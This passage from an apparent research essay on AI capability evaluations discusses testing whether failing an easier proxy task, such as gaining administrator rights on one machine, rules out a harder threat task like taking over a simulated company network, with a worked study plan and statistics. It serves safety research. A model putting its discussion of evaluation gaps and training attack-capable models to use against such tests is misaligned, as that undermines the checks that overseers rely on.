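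These methods bound a model's success rate under the conditions of the test, not what it could do with better tools or more training. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model might pick up missing skills from material it reads while working, so a model that narrowly fails every component test could still do the complete task. Testers who find a violation should therefore give the model the same background material on the easier task that it had on the harder one before concluding that it lacks the easier ability.

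### Three ways to get more evidence

Harmless tasks with a similar structure are the safest source of more data. Researchers could replace a network break-in, for example, with a task in which the model traces a fault through a chain of software services, using clues from each one to reach the next. Many more models can do such tasks, and new versions are easy to make.

The weakness is that a prerequisite in the harmless sequence may not be one in the dangerous sequence. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, study when results on some tasks in a family can support a guarantee about the whole family, but a real attack may not belong to the same family as the harmless tasks. Harmless tasks could still show how reliable expert judgement is. If a red team proposed 40 prerequisites among harmless tasks and models violated six of them, nobody should treat its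 next untested prerequisite as near certain.

Checkpoints and smaller models also cost little to test. A developer might have hundreds of checkpoints, some from the brief period when a model could do the harder task but was still acquiring other skills. Any of them could reveal a violation of the hierarchy, but if none does, together they provide little more evidence for it than one model would. Smaller models are more varied, but most can't do the harder task.

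The most informative approach is to try to build a counterexample. Researchers would start with a model that repeatedly fails both tasks, train it only on the harder one, and then test it on both. Kaur explains why this can be more informative than testing many ordinary models. Finding no counterexample is stronger evidence for the hierarchy if the test was likely to produce one had the hierarchy been false. Suppose that, under a false hierarchy, 5% of ordinary capable models would be counterexamples, but a specially trained model would be one 60% of the time. Finding that one specially trained model is not a counterexample is then as informative as finding none among about 18 ordinary models, because 0.95^18 ≈ 0.4 = 1 − 0.6.

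| After training on the harder task alone | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Passes the harder task, fails the easier one | The easier task is not a prerequisite |
| Passes both | The easier task may be a prerequisite, or the training may have taught it as a side effect |
| Fails the harder task | The training was inadequate, or the model needed the easier skill first |

Only the top row gives a clear answer, and only if the model really has the harder ability. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, 2025) show how misleading a specialist model's score can be. They trained a small Qwen model on about 181,000 questions that combine facts it had memorised with facts supplied in the prompt, such as what the business partner of a magazine's new editor does for a living. The model then answered 90% of questions correctly when the pattern of relationships was familiar, 76%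 when familiar relationships were combined in new ways, and 18% when at least one relationship was unfamiliar.

A specialist like this could get a lucky pass on a harder test that resembled its training data, without having the general skill, so researchers must test it on new kinds of example. Cheng and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning produced broad skill at combined questions only when the model had first learned to use each kind of fact separately. This is evidence that the separate skills help a model *learn* the combined one, but a violation of the hierarchy would be a model that can answer combined questions while failing the separate ones.

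In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), Kordi, Nayak and colleagues tested more directly whether training on hard questions also improves performance on easy ones. They used results from thousands of language models to rank the questions in six benchmarks with the Rasch model, then split each benchmark into ten levels. They fine-tuned seven Qwen and Llama models on one level at a time and tested them on the other levels. Models trained on the hardest questions often did no better on easy ones, and on BIG-Bench Hard they did worse.

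This suggests that researchers could train specialists whose easier skills lag behind. But Kordi and colleagues report average accuracy at each level, so a falling score doesn't show that any model passed a particular hard question while failing its prerequisite. The easy questions were also just the ones more models answered correctly, not prerequisites of the hard ones. And the training sets may have been too small to teach a new skill, with fewer than 80 questions per level in one benchmark and about 1,200 in the largest.

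Building a counterexample for a real threat task would mean deliberately creating a dangerous model. Researchers would normally have to use a harmless task instead, which again leaves open whether the result applies to the real one. If a developer already trains models on attacks in a secure setting to find out what an attacker could achieve, it could also test those models on the easier tasks at little extra risk.

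### A worked study plan

Suppose a developer claims that no model can take over a simulated company network unless it can gain administrator rights on a single unfamiliar machine, by any method. The single machine is the proxy task, and the simulated network stands in for the threat task. A test could proceed as follows:

1. *Fix the claim.* Before seeing any results, the developer publishes the order of the two tasks, the reason for expecting it, and the models it covers. Those might be all general-purpose models, or also versions that outsiders have fine-tuned. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends registering safety studies in this way because their results can affect decisions about release.

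2. *Reserve some models.* Testers use one group of families to find faults in the tasks and settle the scoring. They keep other families untouched for the real test, without splitting any family between the groups. The reserved group should include the newest models, because the developer will apply the hierarchy to a model newer than any in the study.

3. *Make elicitation equal.* Each model gets the same tools, background material and help with the answer format on both tasks. Testers increase the token budget on each task until success rates stop rising. They write ten new versions of each task and allow ten attempts at each version.

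4. *Define the results.* A model passes a task if it succeeds on at least two versions and the logs show no cheating. It fails the proxy only if all 100 attempts fail. Testers give extra attempts to any model whose results fall in between.

5. *Count families.* If 12 reserved families each have a model that passes the harder task, and none shows a violation, the upper bound is 22%. Testers should also report the lower bound they would get by treating every model as independent, so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the assumption. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters. If that effect is a violation rate of 10%, the study needs 29 independent families, and it may have to settle for a weaker claim.

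6. *Look for a counterexample.* Researchers take models from three families that fail both tasks, train them on harder-task examples alone, and test them on new versions of both.

7. *Include a control.* Testers repeat the analysis with an unrelated task that about as many models pass as the proxy. If it also shows no violations, the clean record is no evidence of a specific prerequisite.

Testers should repeat any apparent violation before accepting it. Suppose 40 models pass the harder task, and each succeeds at the proxy on only 5% of attempts. If each model gets 100 attempts at the proxy, a given model has about a 0.6% chance of failing them all, but the chance that at least one of the 40 will is about 21%. The chance that at least one model also fails a second set of 100 is about 0.1%. The second set should use newly written versions of the proxy, since a model may have failed the first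 set because of the wording.

One model is enough to refute the claim if it passes the network task, fails all 200 attempts at the single machine, and has logs showing that it never gained administrator rights without help during its successful takeovers. If a general-purpose model does this, the developer can no longer treat failure on the single machine as ruling out a takeover. If only a specially trained model does, the claim might still hold for general-purpose models on the developer's own servers, but not for open-weight models. The developer may then propose a different prerequisite, such as a choice between two routes, but should test it on models whose results were not used to form it.
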